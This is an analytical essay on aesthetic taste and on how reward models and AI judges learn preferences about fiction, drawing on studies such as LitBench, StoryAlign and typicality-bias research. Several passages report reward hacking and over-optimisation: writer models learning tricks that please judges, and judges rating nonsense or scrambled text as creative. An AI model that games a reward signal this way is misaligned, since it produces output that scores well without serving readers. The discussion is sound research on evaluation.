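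The metaphor also becomes worse evidence of skill as unskilled entrants learn to use it, and this happens sooner the more judges reward it. If unskilled entrants open with a metaphor 60 per cent of the time, as skilled entrants do, it is no longer evidence of skill, and the chance that a story with such an opening is by a skilled writer falls from 60 per cent back to 20. If unskilled entrants do so 90 per cent of the time, the chance is only 14 per cent, and a careful judge should count the metaphor slightly against the story.

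Wear is closest to Manheim and Garrabrant's causal type, in which the person using a relationship changes it by acting on it. In their example, a planner uses a model of wind speeds to decide where to build windmills, and builds so many that they alter the wind. The type is adversarial when somebody else causes the change, such as a writer who has learned what judges like. In either case, even accurate ratings go out of date, and the only remedy is to collect new ones.

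Some evidence for wear comes from studies of single words. *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (Juzek and Ward, 2024) identified 21 words that had become much more common in scientific abstracts and that ChatGPT used more than people did. Juzek and Ward asked 201 people in India to choose between two abstracts for the same paper, one with several of these words and one with none. Participants tended to choose the abstract without the words when the other one had "delve" in its first sentence, but showed no significant preference for the remaining pairs. Juzek and Ward suspect that some participants already associated "delve" with AI, so they may have been suspicious of the word rather than tired of it. They also think that forcing ChatGPT to use particular words may have made some abstracts worse.

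Juzek and Ward (2025) improved the method in a second experiment, reported in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*. They compared versions of Meta's Llama model from before and after preference training. The word "nuanced" appeared 0.6 times per million words in the earlier version's output and 51.4 times in the later version's. They then showed 400 people, mostly in Africa, pairs of abstracts of about the same length, leaving out notorious words such as "delve". Participants chose the abstract with more of the words that were more common in the later version's output 52.4 per cent of the time. A preference this slight is easy to miss in a single comparison, but training applies it repeatedly.

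However, in pairs where the wordier abstract contained "nuanced", people chose that abstract only 46.6 per cent of the time, compared with 54.5 per cent in the other pairs. Juzek and Ward suggest that "nuanced" had begun to stand out, as "delve" had. But they had not planned this comparison and say they would need more data to confirm their interpretation.

### Hydrogen jukeboxes

In 2025 the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist published "hydrogen jukeboxes", an essay examining stories by two AI models, DeepSeek's R1 and an experimental OpenAI model for fiction. The title adapts a phrase from Allen Ginsberg's "Howl" that joins two nouns that don't ordinarily go together. Scott Alexander (2026) explains in *Nostalgebraist's Hydrogen Jukeboxes* that nostalgebraist also borrowed Ginsberg's term "eyeball kick" for a flashy phrase that catches the reader's attention at once. The models' stories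 are full of them. In one, a jar of somebody's laughter shatters and the sound pools on the floorboards "like liquid amber". In another, a woman finds her own shadow under the kitchen table, coiled "like a serpent made of smoke".

Readers may be irritated because the phrases appear too often within a story. Alexander thinks some of them are perfectly meaningful and become grating only when one arrives every three sentences, which fits the curve for metaphors per page. Readers may also tire of seeing the same images in many stories. Coagulopath, a writer he quotes, complains that the models draw on 20 or 30 generic images, such as shadows, echoes and rivers, and that anyone who has read about ten samples of R1 can recognise its style. Suppose a model picks four images for each story at random from a stock of 25. On average, a reader will already have seen 3.3 of the four images in the eleventh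 story. If the stock were 2,500, she would have seen 0.06 of them. Preference training may make this repetition worse. Gwern's note *Generative AI mode collapse* describes a severe loss of variety after such training, with outputs that "start to sound the same".

It is also possible that the evaluators were wrong. Alexander invents the line "Her lips were the whispering echo of a granite conundrum", which he says sounds literary for half a second, until the reader realises it means nothing. If hurried evaluators tend to fall for such lines, they share a bias, and adding more evaluators will not remove it.

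An experiment could test whether readers dislike R1's stories because they are tired of the style or because the stories contain too many images. A reader who dislikes the first R1 story she sees cannot be tired of R1, though she may be tired of similar prose by other writers. If she likes the first story and dislikes the tenth, while new readers like both equally, she is probably tired of the style. If new readers like a story more after half its images are removed, the original had too many.

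Alexander thinks both models write like this because they were "likely" trained on the choices of human raters who had little training themselves. He thinks a model with limited capacity, under strong pressure to please such raters, would learn a few tricks that reliably impress them. For OpenAI's model, this is only a guess.

Guo, Yang and colleagues report in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) that another model, DeepSeek-V3, judged the 66,000 pairs of responses used to train R1's reward model for helpfulness. It judged each pair four times, with the order of the responses shuffled. Untrained human raters therefore did not directly choose R1's style through these comparisons, though human taste may have influenced it indirectly through DeepSeek-V3 or R1's other training data.

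Guo and colleagues used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 training steps, because they found that using them for longer could lead to reward hacking, in which a model learns shortcuts to a high score. They name writing as a task for which it is hard to build a reliable reward model. This is consistent with R1 having learned tricks that scored well, but it does not show that the eyeball kicks were among them. If they were, an AI judge rewarded them, which is less surprising given that AI judges sometimes reward nonsense.

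### Cheap tricks and school essays

Alexander builds a theory of taste on this example. He proposes that bad taste is the overuse of tricks that are easy even for an unskilled artist and impress an inexperienced audience, but irritate experienced people because they have met them so often. Good taste avoids these tricks so that the audience can attend to subtler patterns that only a master could produce. His favourite examples come from his small children, who like rainbow colours, sparkles, smiling animals, juice and a relentlessly cheerful song called "Choo Choo Train".

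The theory explains why a list of good techniques is never enough to produce good writing. "It's not X, it's Y" makes a point clearly and vividly, but becomes unbearable when a model uses it in every paragraph. The theory also explains why taste can change quickly without anyone having been wrong, since a trick may be fresh to one generation and stale to the next. This explains sudden changes in architectural fashion better than Alexander's earlier posts did, in which those changes led him to suspect that taste was largely a set of arbitrary rules.

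But the three parts of his definition do not always go together. Homer repeatedly calls the dawn rosy-fingered, which is very easy to do, and experienced readers have not tired of the *Odyssey*. A trick can also be difficult and still tiresome, like a novel that avoids the letter "e" for no reason. Ease and overuse seem to matter mainly when readers valued the trick as a sign of something else. If a metaphor pleased them because it suggested an attentive mind, it will stop pleasing them once they know anyone can produce one. Homer's audience presumably did not treat the repeated phrase as proof of his skill.

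Alexander finds the same mechanism in Kenyan schools. The writer Marcus Olang' describes the composition paper in the old primary school leaving exam in *I'm Kenyan. I Don't Write Like ChatGPT. ChatGPT Writes Like Me* (July 2025). The paper lasted forty minutes and was marked out of 40. A good result could decide which secondary school a child went to, so teachers drilled their classes in what examiners rewarded. An essay had to open with a proverb or a powerful statement. Pupils wrote that people "strode purposefully" or "trudged wearily" instead of walked, and they filled exercise books with lists of "wow words".

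A rich vocabulary is a reasonable sign that a child reads a lot, and an examiner can notice it quickly. Once every class memorises vocabulary lists, it mainly shows that the child has memorised them. In a similar example from Manheim and Garrabrant, a teacher trains pupils in test-taking, which makes their marks on one test a poorer guide to their marks on another. The children who memorised the lists did learn the words, and some of them now write for a living and are told that they sound like AI.

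Olang' traces his style to this formal education and argues that ChatGPT resembles people like him, not the other way round. Alexander interprets the exam as people with limited English writing under pressure for examiners with limited English. The explanation may not need the limited English, since a fluent examiner with a large pile of scripts would have the same reason to look for quick signs of quality. Juzek and Ward similarly suggest that rushed evaluators may treat certain words as a sign of quality. Others have proposed that models overuse "delve" because it is common in the English of African evaluators. Juzek and Ward found no evidence for this when they compared regional varieties of English, although most of their samples were small.

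### The expert's boredom and the child's delight

Alexander doubts his own theory because if we condemn every trick that bores experts, and then every slightly harder trick that bores them next, we might end up with art that ten geniuses can make and ten connoisseurs can enjoy, while everyone else finds nearly everything ugly. He imagines a superintelligence that finds all human art crude and admires only a sphere whose texture varies imperceptibly. We would not give up our art for the sphere, so he asks why anyone should give up what they love because a human expert is tired of it. People with refined taste may reply that their pleasures are greater. Alexander is sceptical, because such people spend much of their time saying that each other's art is bad, and because his daughter gets more joy from "Choo Choo Train" than he can remember getting from anything.

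Readers can tire of a convention because they have learned something about it. A reader who has read a hundred descriptions of shadows coiling like smoke may have noticed that the image would fit any story equally well, and she can point this out to someone who has read only one. Hume required judges to compare works for much the same reason. The experienced reader's boredom deserves attention because of what she noticed, and a newcomer who sees it too may agree with her.

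Sometimes, though, boredom is just fatigue. An editor on her five-hundredth submission may dislike a fine metaphor only because she has read too many that day. Her verdict is then no more authoritative than that of Hume's man with a fever, and the metaphor gives a fresh reader no reason to share her dislike. Similarly, adults being bored by "Choo Choo Train" doesn't show that a child who loves it has overlooked anything.

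Even a reader's fatigue with a model's habits can matter to a developer. Someone who asks the same model for a story every evening will soon know its habits as well as any editor, and evaluators who saw only one story can't tell the developer how she will feel by then. Her boredom is no more authoritative a judgment of the story than a newcomer's delight, but it better predicts whether she will enjoy the next one.

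### What "failure" means without a ground truth

The formula 6d − d² defined each page's quality by assumption, and nobody has such a formula for real pages. A sceptic who denies any shared fact about quality could object that metaphors never tracked quality, so they could not have stopped tracking it.

Over-optimisation can occur even if there is no ground truth for creative quality. It requires only that a proxy score rises while something else the developer cares about stalls or falls, and that something can be another evaluator preference. It could be the same reader's verdict after she has reread the story or read twenty more like it, the verdict of readers the developer never asked, or the verdict of qualified judges who have read with care. Researchers can at least try to measure each of these.

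These comparisons can have different results. Here are invented figures for how often people chose an ornate style, and a difficult experimental one, over plain prose.

| Who chose | Ornate over plain | Experimental over plain |
|---|---|---|
| First readers, at once | 70% | 25% |
| The same readers, a month later | 40% | 35% |
| New readers elsewhere, at once | 65% | 20% |
| Qualified judges | 30% | 75% |

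A developer who trained on the first readers' immediate choices would get ornate prose. The training would succeed when measured against new readers but fail by the first readers' own later verdict, and the qualified judges would agree that it failed. A developer who trained on the judges' choices instead would get experimental prose, which most of the ordinary readers still reject after a month. More data would not resolve this conflict, because it would remain even if every percentage in the table were accurate.

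The views about quality disagree on which of these comparisons is about quality. On the response-dependent view, it is the last row, provided the judges are qualified. A realist would treat every row as fallible evidence and might trust the judges and the later verdicts more. A sceptic can treat all four rows as facts about what people like and choose between them for practical reasons, for example because the people who pay for the model will keep encountering its style after the first day.

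A reader's later verdict on a story does not necessarily correct her earlier one. She may look back and decide that an impressive phrase misled her. But people also wish they could read a favourite detective novel again for the first time, and they don't think their first excitement was a mistake. It would help to ask her whether she feels misled or just misses the first reading, and to have her reread the story after a long break, when any fatigue should have worn off.

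Disagreement between raters and other readers is even harder to classify. Juzek and Ward point out that the workers who rate outputs for technology companies are often young and live in poorer countries, while most complaints about words such as "delve" have come from richer ones. If the raters really like these words, the models have learned the raters' preferences, and the complaints show only that other people have different ones. If the raters were skimming and would not endorse their choices on a second reading, the training failed by the raters' own standards too. Juzek and Ward say their results cannot yet distinguish these possibilities.

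Alexander's daughter may find "Choo Choo Train" unbearable by the age of ten. Its makers will still have succeeded if they wanted to delight a toddler, though not if they wanted to write a song she would love all her life.

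## What reward models and AI judges have learned about writing

How good a reward model is depends on whose preferences its makers wanted it to match. Researchers usually test one by measuring how often it picks the same text as human evaluators did, but the evaluators and their reasons for choosing differ from study to study. In one study they were Reddit users upvoting stories they enjoyed, and in another they were trained annotators applying a rubric. A model could match 80 per cent of the first group's choices and do no better than chance on the second group's.

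### Upvotes on Reddit

Fein and colleagues published LitBench in July 2025. Its stories come from a Reddit forum where users post prompts, others reply with stories, and readers can upvote the replies. The researchers paired stories that answered the same prompt and treated the one with more upvotes as better. They used 43,827 pairs from before 2023 to train reward models and 2,480 later pairs to test them.

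A story's vote count depends on when it was posted as well as on what readers thought of it. Early stories collect votes for longer, so the researchers kept only pairs in which the winner had appeared later than the loser. They also dropped stories with fewer than ten upvotes and pairs with similar counts. The longer story had won in 65 per cent of the remaining pairs, so they discarded pairs until longer and shorter stories won equally often. A small reward model trained on 395,000 pairs without the timing rule never exceeded 65 per cent accuracy on the test. Another, trained on about a million pairs with the timing rule but no correction for length, reached 70 per cent and picked the longer story in most cases.

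Readers may also follow one another, as the Music Lab listeners did, because Reddit usually shows how popular a story already is. Fein and colleagues acknowledge that people also upvote for social reasons, and that Reddit's users are disproportionately male, educated and middle-aged. They read 50 pairs themselves and found that the winners often had a twist or a joke, such as a tyrant queen who wins over her opponents with absurd politeness, while the losers were often dry or hard to follow. An upvote therefore seems to measure whether a story entertained a forum reader, probably on a single reading, the kind Hume trusted least.

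The best AI judge without special training, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, picked the winner in 73 per cent of the test pairs, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Several small open models scored only 56 to 60 per cent. The best trained reward models reached 78 per cent, although they were much smaller than Claude. All the judges date from the first half of 2025 or earlier, so these scores are weak evidence of what current models can do.

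It is hard to know how good 78 per cent is, because the votes depend partly on luck. Suppose Reddit could rerun each contest with new voters, and the more appealing story would win 85 per cent of the time. A model that always recognised the more appealing story would then match the recorded winner in 85 per cent of pairs, and two runs of the same contest would pick the same winner 74.5 per cent of the time. Each contest happened only once, so nobody knows the highest accuracy a model could actually reach.

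Fein and colleagues also tested their reward model on new stories. They generated 64 stories for each of 40 prompts with GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, then used the reward model to pick the best and worst. When 46 crowd workers in the United States and Britain compared the two, they chose the top-ranked story 57 per cent of the time and the bottom-ranked one 41 per cent. The reward model outperformed Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which did no better than chance, but the result is modest because the best and worst of 64 stories should be easier to tell apart than two random ones.

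### Trained annotators with a rubric

*Beyond Correctness* (Ying, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces WritingPreferenceBench, a test whose labels were designed not to depend on popularity. It contains 1,200 English and 600 Chinese pairs of AI-generated texts. After removing texts with serious errors, the researchers had 11 annotators with eight hours' training score the rest from 0 to 3. A 3 meant creative work fit to publish, a 2 meant competent but predictable, and a 1 meant formulaic. A pair entered the test only if its scores differed by at least a point and at least two of three annotators agreed on the better text.

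These labels record how people apply one standard. Under the guidelines, annotators had to check that a text had not sacrificed fluency for "overly ornate or complex sentences". An annotator who followed them might lean towards the plain passage about the coat, so a model that scored the ornate one higher could lose marks even if most readers also preferred the ornate one. The test includes product manuals and meeting minutes as well as fiction and poetry, so it measures more than creative quality.

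The four standard reward models, which output only a score, averaged 52.7 per cent, and 14 general-purpose AI judges averaged 53.9. A reward model that writes out its reasoning before choosing reached 81.8 per cent. Ying and colleagues infer that judging subjective quality may require such reasoning. The individual results support this inference much less than the two headline figures do.

| Reward model | Reasons first? | English | Chinese |
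|---|---|---|---|
| AceMath-7B | No | 46.8% | 53.5% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | No | 62.6% | 55.6% |
| Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B | No | 53.1% | 52.0% |
| Skywork-Gemma-2-27B | No | 46.8% | 51.2% |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-7B | Yes | 56.8% | 50.3% |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-14B | Yes | 62.5% | 62.6% |
| RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B | Yes | 81.8% | 73.3% |

The 81.8 per cent score comes from one model in one language. Another reasoning model of the same series and size scored 25 points lower in English, so reasoning alone cannot explain that score. RM-Mistral, which does not reason, did as well in English as the larger of the other two reasoning models. Reasoning didn't reliably help the general-purpose judges either. OpenAI's o3 scored 48.1 per cent in English, while the best general-purpose judge, Doubao-1.5-Pro, scored 68.7 per cent without reasoning. On LitBench, training a reward model to reason before judging lowered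 its accuracy from 78 to 72 per cent.

The average for the standard models is also less informative than it looks. It includes AceMath, which Nvidia built to score mathematics. AceMath's English results match Skywork-Gemma's to the decimal in seven of eight genres, which suggests a copying error. The researchers also did not really match the texts for length. The preferred English texts average 1,450 words and the rejected ones 840, so a model that favors long texts would have an advantage.

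Ying and colleagues also stress how much each model's accuracy varies between genres. On Chinese poetry, one standard model scored 18.2 per cent and another 81.8 per cent. But nearly all the scores for that genre are multiples of one-eleventh, so it probably contains only about 11 pairs, of which these two models got two and nine right. With so many models and genres, chance would produce some scores like these.

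The test shows that a reward model can do well on general benchmarks, which mostly reward safety, accuracy and following instructions, and still predict these annotators' taste poorly. It does not show that such models can only detect errors, because the people whose choices trained them may have had definite preferences among error-free texts that differed from these annotators' preferences.

### Labels that began as AI votes

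*StoryAlign* (Xia, Peng and colleagues, May 2026) gave models a harder choice, with one preferred story and three others in each item. The test has 1,133 items, and guessing would be right 25 per cent of the time. To choose the preferred story, the researchers first had four AI models score the candidates. If the models' rankings largely agreed, people checked the majority choice; if the rankings differed strongly, people ranked the stories themselves. People checking a proposed answer will probably accept it unless it looks clearly wrong, so the labels may lean towards the four models' preferences.

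The best existing judge, GPT-4o, scored 66.3 per cent. Xia and colleagues trained their own reward model on about 100,000 pairs, and it scored 75.0 per cent. Only about 6,000 of those pairs came from readers' behaviour, such as how many people had read each story. In about 30,000 others, the winner was a story by a person and the loser was an AI's rewrite of it, often with a deliberate flaw such as an ending that didn't fit. An AI model picked the winner in roughly half of all the pairs.

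Guessing would be right about 25 per cent of the time, but some general-purpose reward models scored well below that, and one scored only 14.9 per cent. With more than a thousand items, bad luck cannot explain a score that low, so this model must consistently favour something that counts against a text in the labels. A model trained on professional writers' edits scored 24.0 per cent, about the same as guessing.

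Existing models did worse when the preferred story was by a person, and Xia and colleagues conclude that the models favour AI writing. However, the human story is the correct answer in every item that includes one. A model could therefore do well by recognising human prose, and a reader who preferred an AI story would be marked wrong. Many of the readers who rated ChatGPT's poems above those of famous poets would presumably have scored badly too.

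In a smaller experiment, the researchers used Llama 3.1 to generate 16 stories for each of about 100 story ideas. Two people ranked the stories, and a senior annotator settled disagreements. The new reward model's top choice ranked below a rival model's less than 30 per cent of the time. Because it used people's own rankings, this experiment is better evidence than the main test that the model can predict what people like, at least among stories by one language model.

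### Nonsense with a literary sound

In the benchmarks, models choose between texts that someone might plausibly have written. Christoph Heilig, a researcher at Ludwig Maximilian University in Munich, instead tested how GPT models rate increasingly strange texts. According to The Star's *ChatGPT's taste for literary nonsense sparks alarm*, an AFP report from March 2026, he started with three plain sentences about a man who walks down a rainy street and sees a surveillance camera. He then wrote more and more far-fetched versions, adding references to the body, film noir atmosphere and technical jargon, and repeatedly asked the models to rate each version's literary quality out of ten.

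One of the most extreme versions read "corpus haemorrhaged through cryptographic hash, eschaton pooling in existential void". The models consistently rated such nonsense above plainer text, even with their reasoning features switched on. The Star gives no numerical scores, so the size of the effect is unclear. It also quotes no reply from OpenAI. After Heilig published a similar experiment in August 2025, he noticed GPT describing some of his phrases as a "literary experiment" and suspected that someone at OpenAI had taught it to recognise them. If so, the change addressed those phrases but not the underlying preference. He tested models from GPT-5, released in August 2025, to GPT-5.4, the newest at the time, so his results cannot show whether later models have the same preference.

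A judge that rewards words like "void" and "hum" may be extrapolating from ordinary fiction to sentences unlike any its evaluators rated, as the straight line did for pages with ten metaphors. But Heilig also found that adding nonsense to an argument could raise or lower a model's assessment of it, so the effect may have more to do with confusion than with taste.

Henry Shevlin, a University of Cambridge researcher who was not involved in the tests, told AFP that it wasn't clear to him that people are so different from the models. If hurried readers also gave the nonsense high marks, the models might have learned to do so from them.

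### Typicality bias

Human evaluators' preference for familiar text can also cause problems. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (Nik Khah and Bahreini, 2026) explains that Zhang and colleagues, who named this preference typicality bias in 2025, traced the sameness of models' writing partly to it. Even a slight bias of this kind can greatly narrow a model's output.

Suppose a model can open a story in five equally good ways, and uses them 40, 30, 15, 10 and 5 per cent of the time. Evaluators slightly prefer familiar openings, so that the reward for each is 0.2 times the natural logarithm of its original probability. By the Bradley–Terry formula, they would choose the most familiar opening over the least familiar about 60 per cent of the time. Training then maximises the reward minus a penalty for drifting from the original model. If β is the strength of the penalty, the best solution is

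new probability ∝ old probability × exp(reward / β)

With β at 0.1, this amounts to cubing the old probabilities and rescaling them to add up to 100 per cent. The five openings now appear 67, 28, 3.5, 1.0 and 0.1 per cent of the time. The least familiar opening used to begin one story in 20 and now begins fewer than one in 700, although it is as good as the others.

The reward model in this example predicts the evaluators' choices exactly. The variety disappears because training turns a mild preference into something close to a rule. So when a model's stories all sound alike, we can't conclude that its reward model was wrong about what evaluators prefer.

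### Predictable writers, unmoved judges

Training that makes a model write more predictably might also make it prefer predictable writing when it acts as a judge. AI judges would then reward a habit that developers should worry about. Nik Khah and Bahreini tested this in September 2026 with OLMo-2 and Zephyr, two families of small open models whose developers released a copy after each stage of training. In both families, the base model first learns to imitate example answers and then from pairs of answers ranked by preference.

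Each copy wrote about 20 stories for each of ten prompts. The researchers measured how surprising each story was by recording the probability that the other family's base model gave to each next word or part of a word. By this measure, the trained OLMo-2 models' stories were 7 to 9 per cent less surprising than the base model's, and the trained Zephyr models' were 24 to 25 per cent less surprising.

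Almost all of this change came from imitating example answers, before the models were trained on any preference pairs. Typicality bias in the pairs therefore cannot explain it, although the examples may have passed on a similar bias if a preference-trained model wrote them. Preference training did affect a second measure, by increasing how familiar the stories were to the family's own fully trained model relative to its base model.

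The copies then judged 200 pairs of stories by the other family. The researchers estimated that, when asked which story was better, no trained judge's preference for the more predictable one grew by as much as a percentage point. They used only ten prompts, so they could not rule out an increase of about 5 points for the pairs that differed most in predictability. A model can apparently pick up a way of writing without coming to prefer it in others' work.

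This is evidence against the idea that any model trained on evaluators' choices will also favor the familiar when it judges. It doesn't refute Zhang and colleagues, whose claim was about human evaluators. Both families are small and were already old by 2026, so larger or newer models may behave differently.

Training did change the judges in other ways. Nik Khah and Bahreini had each judge compare stories with copies whose words were in random order. When asked which was better, every judge picked the real story at least 88 per cent of the time. When asked which was more creative, the two base models still passed, but all five trained models failed. One version of Zephyr chose the scrambled text 87 per cent of the time. The researchers suspect that it treats "creative" as meaning "unusual", which would ignore the part of the standard definition that rules out what Kant called original nonsense.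 Most of the other trained judges tended to pick whichever text came first.

The researchers also tried to produce pairs of stories that were equally good but not equally predictable. Making the writer's word choices more random lowered predictability, but it also produced stories that contradicted themselves. In one, a river appears on a map but later hasn't existed for centuries. The two researchers read eight pairs without knowing which story was which, and preferred the more predictable story in six. Eight pairs are very few, but they suggest that a preference for predictable stories can partly be a preference for stories that make sense. Studies of typicality bias therefore need to measure predictability and coherence separately.

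### Training writers on a model's verdicts

Most of the studies so far test judges on fixed sets of texts. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) used AI judges to train writing models and measured the models' progress with a separate reference model. This reference model, a version of Qwen3 trained on 21,000 LitBench pairs, agreed with Reddit votes on 79 per cent of pairs it had not seen.

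The reference model also labelled the pairs used to train smaller judges. One of these judges agreed with it 83 per cent of the time, but if the two models' errors were unrelated, the judge would agree with the original votes only about 69 per cent of the time. Improvement in this study meant that a writer's stories scored higher with a model of Reddit voters. No person read the stories to check whether they were better.

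Judges that reasoned before choosing matched the reference model more often than judges that answered at once. But in seven of eight comparisons, the reference model gave its highest ratings to writers trained by the judges that answered at once. The two kinds of judge were trained by different methods, so reasoning may not explain the difference. In a separate test, a partly trained judge that was 79 per cent accurate produced a better writer than its final version, which was 82 per cent accurate.

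Training with one reasoning judge improved the writer at first and then made it worse. The writer's rating rose to 803, then fell to 501 by the last step the researchers compared. At that step, a writer trained with a Qwen3 model that had no special training as a judge was rated 542. This looks like over-optimisation. The judge had predicted the reference model's preferences well among stories by people, but its predictions got worse as the writer's stories changed.

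Raychev and colleagues checked part of their main result with a second, larger Qwen3 model. It preferred stories from the writers trained by judges that answer at once in 42 of 80 comparisons, which they call inconclusive. If their ratings follow the usual Elo scale from chess, the reference model's ratings imply that those writers should have won about three-quarters of the time. Much of their advantage may therefore have been specific to the reference model, or have come from using that model's ratings to choose each writer's best moment in training.

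### Proxies or accurate preferences?

As with words such as "delve", the models may have learned proxies instead of quality, or they may have learned their evaluators' preferences accurately while their critics have different ones. Both could be true, since a model might predict Reddit's votes perfectly even if votes are a poor guide to merit. Whether a model learned its evaluators' preferences is a narrower question, and researchers can test it by checking whether the same evaluators still agree with the model on unfamiliar kinds of text. If it learned only features that accompanied their past choices, they should begin to disagree with it.

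Most of the benchmark results don't show whether a model has learned readers' preferences or a proxy for them. The 78 per cent on LitBench comes from stories of the same kind as the training pairs, where a good proxy and an accurate preference lead to the same predictions. WritingPreferenceBench compares models with annotators whose choices were not used in training, so a low score may only mean that those annotators have different tastes from the people whose choices were used. The crowd workers' 57 per cent is ambiguous too, because both the readers and the kind of story had changed. Showing the same AI stories to Reddit users would have helped to separate the effects of these two changes.

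In LitBench's data, the longer story won about two-thirds of the time. A model trained on these pairs without correcting for length exaggerated that tendency. It strongly favored the longer story in most cases, and did worse when length no longer helped predict the winner. The readers may have liked longer stories because more happened in them, or may not have cared about length at all.

The October study comes closest to the right test because the same reference model supplied the judges' labels and rated the new stories. Some writers' ratings fell as training continued, so their judges had not fully learned the reference model's preferences. Other writers kept nearly all their gains, so some judges remained useful on unfamiliar text. But the reference model may respond oddly to AI stories, and the result concerns how well one model learned from another. No study here repeats the design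 with people in place of the reference model.

The scrambled stories are the clearest evidence of a proxy, because it is hard to believe that any evaluator taught a model to call jumbled words more creative. But the same models could still tell which text was better, so the failure lies more in how they judge creativity than in their preferences as a whole. Heilig's nonsense sentences also suggest a proxy, but they are weaker evidence because people might rate the same sentences surprisingly highly.

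Another fault in the October study fits neither explanation well. In one of the settings where answering at once produced the higher-rated writer, 94 per cent of that writer's stories began with the same line. A judge that compares two stories at a time cannot penalise this repetition, because an opening line that both stories share gives no reason to choose either. A perfect model of human evaluators who also compared stories in pairs would have missed it too.

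## What to train on if quality is, or is not, a fact

A developer who wants a model to write good stories has to decide whose choices to collect, how to combine them and when to stop training. Each decision depends on which of the three families of answer about quality the developer accepts.

### Correcting the raters

If quality is independent of every judge, a rating is an imperfect measurement of it, and the developer should find out how raters go wrong and correct for it. Some errors are easy to correct. If raters tend to pick whichever passage they see first, showing each pair in both orders cancels the effect. If they favour long stories regardless of what happens in them, the developer can estimate how much an extra hundred words adds to a story's chance of winning and subtract that from its score.

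But longer stories may win because more happens in them, in which case correcting for length also removes some of the quality. The developer could check by padding stories with sentences that add nothing and seeing whether raters prefer the padded versions. This works because hardly anyone thinks padding improves a story. She can't test a preference for ornate prose this way, because people who disagree about the coat passages disagree about whether the extra imagery is padding.

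A realist about quality has no independent way to check a rater's judgment, as one can check a thermometer by putting it in melting ice. Statistical models can estimate each rater's reliability from how often she agrees with the others, but they treat what the raters agree on as the truth, so they keep any bias that everyone shares. In practice, a realist has to rely on the verdicts of the people she thinks least likely to be wrong, which is close to Hume's view.

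### Choosing judges and giving them time

If quality is what qualified judges would approve, the developer should spend more on each verdict. She could test whether applicants notice small changes planted in texts, and hire people who have read widely in the kind of writing they will judge. Each judge would read a story at least twice, some days apart and alongside other stories of its kind, and the developer would train on the later verdict. If Hume is right that florid writing pleases at first but soon palls, a single quick reading would bias the data toward it.

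Suppose a careful judge has a 70 per cent chance of picking the passage that such judges generally prefer. The majority of five such judges will pick it about 84 per cent of the time. Adding hurried readers does not remove a bias they share, so five careful judgments can be more useful than fifty quick ones.

The developer can also train her judges, but if she teaches them to dislike similes, their verdicts on similes will only reflect her teaching. It is safer to train them to notice details than to teach them which details are good. If the judges still split after rereading and discussion, neither passage is better on this view, and she should record the split instead of forcing a winner.

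### Saying whose taste it is

If there is no shared fact about quality, the developer cannot defend her data by saying the raters are right. She should say whose preferences the model serves, such as those of a magazine's subscribers or the model's current user, and why. She should also record who made each choice and fit a separate score for each reader or group. A new reader will have made few choices, so the model could start from the scores fitted to readers who made similar ones.

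On this view, the developer doesn't have to give people whatever they already like. An expressivist who admires plain prose can try to win readers over to it, but she should tell them she is promoting a taste, since she can't claim to be correcting a mistake.

### Two tastes and a bland compromise

Combining the ratings of readers with different tastes can produce something that is no reader's first choice. Suppose readers rate each of three styles out of ten.

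| | Style X | Style Y | Style Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the readers | 10 | 2 | 7 |
| The other half | 2 | 10 | 7 |
| Mean | 6 | 6 | 7 |

Style Z has the highest mean rating, although it is nobody's favourite. In pairwise votes, all three styles tie. Half the readers prefer X to Y, and the other half prefer Y. The readers who love X choose it over Z, while the others choose Z, and Y ties with Z in the same way. The Bradley–Terry formula therefore gives all three styles the same score. If the developer modelled the two groups separately, every reader could have a style she rates 10.

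Whether Z is a good choice depends on if all readers get the same story. A newspaper that prints one story for everybody might sensibly choose Z, because then nobody has to read a story she rates 2. A model that writes a new story for each user doesn't need to compromise.

A realist would say that at least some of these readers misjudged X or Y, but the mean does not show which readers did. If all the readers were qualified and read carefully, a follower of Hume would conclude that neither X nor Y is better.

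### What a reward model learns from mixed readers

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, study what happens when readers differ in ways that the reward model's input doesn't record, such as who they are, what mood they are in and how they interpreted their instructions. They call these differences hidden context. They prove that the usual training method, which fits Bradley–Terry scores, then ranks works by a voting rule called the Borda count. A work's Borda count is the share of readers who prefer it to another work, averaged over all the other works.

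Fitting the formula as closely as possible makes each work's total predicted wins match its total actual wins, apart from a small technical correction. A work with a higher score has more predicted wins, so it must also have more actual wins. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons, with every pair compared equally often, and a reward model flexible enough to give any work any score.

Now suppose that 60 per cent of readers love X and 40 per cent love Y, with the same ratings as before. X beats each of the other styles 60 per cent of the time, so its Borda count is 60 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for Z and 40 per cent for Y. X wins even though Z still has the highest mean rating, at 7 against 6.8 for X, because the Borda count doesn't measure how much the minority dislikes X.

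The result also depends on which other works are in the data. Suppose the developer adds two imitations of Y, and every reader ranks both just below Y. X still beats every rival 60 per cent of the time. Y beats each of X and Z 40 per cent of the time and beats both imitations every time, so its Borda count rises to 70 per cent. Y now has the highest score, although most readers still prefer X to Y. A collection with many weak ornate stories could therefore raise the score of a good ornate one even if no reader's preferences changed.

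Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method can always recover the ranking by mean rating from choices alone. In the example of the three styles, if everyone rated Z 3 instead of 7, every reader would still put the styles in the same order and make the same choices, but Z would have the lowest mean instead of the highest. A developer who cares about the mean therefore has to ask people how much they like each story, although one person's 7 may be another's 5. However, the usual scores do rank works by their means if the hidden differences act like random noise that affects every work in the same way.

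As a partial remedy, Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a reward model that predicts a range of scores for each text instead of a single number. The model could not learn these ranges from comparisons among the three styles alone, because every vote is an even split. It would also need comparisons with, say, a story everyone rates 5 and another everyone rates 8. Z would always beat the first and lose to the second, while X would beat each half the time, which would show that readers are divided over X.

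They tested the idea on chatbot responses that some evaluators had compared for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. The text of the responses explained 89 per cent of the variation in predicted scores with only the helpfulness data, 77 per cent with only the harmlessness data, and 53 per cent with the two mixed. The lower figure for the mixed data reflected a disagreement that nobody had labelled. They also tried scoring each response by the low end of its range of predicted scores. On prompts meant to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers, a standard reward model scored the harmful answer higher 25 per cent of the time, and using the low end reduced this to 13 per cent.

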